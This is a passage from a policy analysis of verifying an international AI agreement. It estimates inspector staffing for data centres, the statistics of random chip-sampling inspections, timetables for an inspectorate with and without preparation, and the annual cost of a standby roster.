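The OPCW has only about 100 inspectors, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. Staffing two posts at each of just 20 data centres would take more than twice that many people. The IAEA, with a few hundred inspectors, carries out around 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or just over two per facility. Data centres would need more people per site because occasional visits would miss short training runs. Two posts per site is not excessive compared with the Votkinsk missile factory, where the United States kept up to 30 people for 13 years. The same number at each of 60 data centres would come to 1,800 people.

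If remote monitoring with cameras and seals replaced one of the two posts at each site, the round-the-clock staff for 60 sites would fall from 600 to 300, plus a few people to watch the screens. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that inspectors from international institutions use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. But each host would have to accept foreign cameras in its data centres.

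AI specialists make up about 6% of the total, but they could take the longest to find. Recruiting the 600 day-and-night staff would take 8 to 19 weeks at the pace of the OSCE's missions in Kosovo and Ukraine. Recruiting the 48 specialists would take 48 weeks at the British institute's rough average of one a week. The number of specialists is also the least certain figure in the table. If every site needed its own team of four, 60 sites would need 240 specialists.

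### Counting chips with a sample

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every one. Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips and 1% of them are missing. Each time inspectors pick a random entry from the list and look for that chip, they have a 99% chance of finding it in place. The chance that 299 random checks all find the chip in place is 0.99^299, or about 5%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If the percentage missing is the same, the number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the site.

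If p is the share of chips missing, the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of finding a gap is ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

| Share of chips missing | Random checks needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If a pair of inspectors needs five minutes to reach, open and check each chip's server, 299 checks would take that pair about 25 hours. Two pairs could finish in less than two working days. Inspectors would have to choose the chips themselves shortly before checking them, because a company that knew the sample in advance could make sure those chips were there.

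Small gaps are much harder to find. If only 16 of the 100,000 chips were missing, inspectors would have to check about 17,000 to have the same chance of noticing. Even if all 299 chips in a sample are accounted for, 1% of the site's chips, or 1,000, could still be missing. On the assumptions used earlier, 1,000 H100s could in about 23 days perform the 10^24 operations that Scher and colleagues would ban.

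A sample drawn from a company's list of declared chips cannot reveal chips the company left off the list, or show what the listed chips have been used for. A company could also move the same chips from one data centre to the next ahead of the inspectors. Seals would help prevent this, as would counting chips at several sites on the same day, which takes more teams.

### Two timetables

Both timetables assume that the agreement applies from signature, that governments cooperate and that there are 60 declared sites. Ten teams inspect the sites, and each visit takes one to two weeks. The teams use equipment that is already on sale, because nobody knows how long it would take to develop trustworthy devices for monitoring chips. The durations in the timetable without preparation come from the missions described earlier.

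| Step | Days | Can start after | Where the durations come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head, money and first staff | 60–120 | Signature | INF inspection agency, UNMOVIC |
| Recruitment | 35–115 | Head and money | INF inspection agency, OPCW vacancy notice |
| Training | 30–140 | Recruitment | UNMOVIC, OPCW |
| Acceptance of names, and visas | 30 | Recruitment | INF Treaty |
| Ordinary equipment | 97–147 | Head and money | OSCE drones, UN communications equipment |
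| Site declarations | 30 | Signature | OPCW |
| Travel and first site visit | 4 | All of the above | OPCW in Syria |

With the shortest durations, equipment is ready last, and the first inspection takes place on day 161 (60 + 97 + 4). With the longest, staff are ready last, and the first inspection takes place on day 379 (120 + 115 + 140 + 4). The INF agency took 168 days from the president's order and the OPCW took about 213 from the 65th ratification, both within this range. The IAEA was much faster in 1991, reaching Iraq in 41 days with its own staff and borrowed equipment.

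In the prepared case, the inspectorate has already chosen its head, trained a roster and used its fund to buy ordinary equipment. The host has accepted the names and issued long-term visas. The parties name their ten largest sites when they sign. The inspectors then need only as long as the OPCW took to reach Syria (4 days) or UNMOVIC took to start inspecting in Iraq (19 days). Both of those teams were permanent staff, so a roster of people with other jobs might be slower.

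| Milestone | No preparation | Trained roster, accepted names and a fund |
|---|---|---|
| First inspection | Day 161–379 | Day 4–19 |
| Baseline inspections finished at all 60 sites | Day 203–463 | Day 65–103 |

If AI systems kept improving at the newest rate mentioned earlier, the tasks they can complete would become 2.8 to 11 times as long before an unprepared inspectorate reached its first site. The tasks would become at most 13% longer before a prepared inspectorate did so.

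Security clearance could add a long delay in the unprepared case. If it took 180 days and ran alongside training, the earliest first inspection would move from day 161 to day 279, and the latest from day 379 to day 419. A roster would avoid much of this delay because its members could get clearance before they were needed.

Preparation by the inspectorate does not speed up the declarations or shorten each visit. In the fastest prepared case, the teams finish the ten largest sites on day 11 and then wait until day 30 for the other governments' lists. Late declarations, which were common under the chemical weapons treaty, would prolong that wait.

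Settling the terms of access could delay even a well-prepared team. If the agreement left those terms undecided and they took as long to settle as they did at Anthropic and OpenAI, the first inspection could not begin for 33 to 65 days. A host that refused entry could delay it far longer, as Syria and Iraq did.

The prepared timetable also ends with the baseline round. Ten teams can visit 60 sites in turn but cannot stay at all of them. Permanent monitoring would need the hundreds of staff in the earlier estimate, so the inspectorate would have to start recruiting them while inspectors on the roster carried out the first inspections.

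### What the roster would cost

Suppose the roster has 200 people. Sixty are AI specialists who cost $400,000 a year each, and the other 140 cost $150,000 each. All train for one month a year. Twenty permanent staff, who cost an average of $250,000 a year each, run the roster and plan the inspections.

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Permanent staff | $5.0 million |
| One month's pay for 60 AI specialists | $2.0 million |
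| One month's pay for 140 other inspectors | $1.75 million |
| Equipment upkeep | $2.0 million |
| Field exercise | $2–10 million |
| Total | About $13–21 million |

The exercise is the most uncertain cost. Its upper figure is close to the cost of the CTBTO's large exercise in Jordan, but a rehearsal at one or two domestic data centres should be much cheaper. The whole roster would cost about as much each year as 400 to 700 H100 chips at their 2025 price.

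Under the earlier assumptions about training and clearances, about 120 of the 200 could leave immediately if their employers had promised to release them and the host had accepted everyone on the list. Ten teams of ten, each with about three AI specialists, would use 100 of them.

The fund for the inspections themselves would be separate. Paying those 100 inspectors for a year would cost about $22.5 million, before travel.
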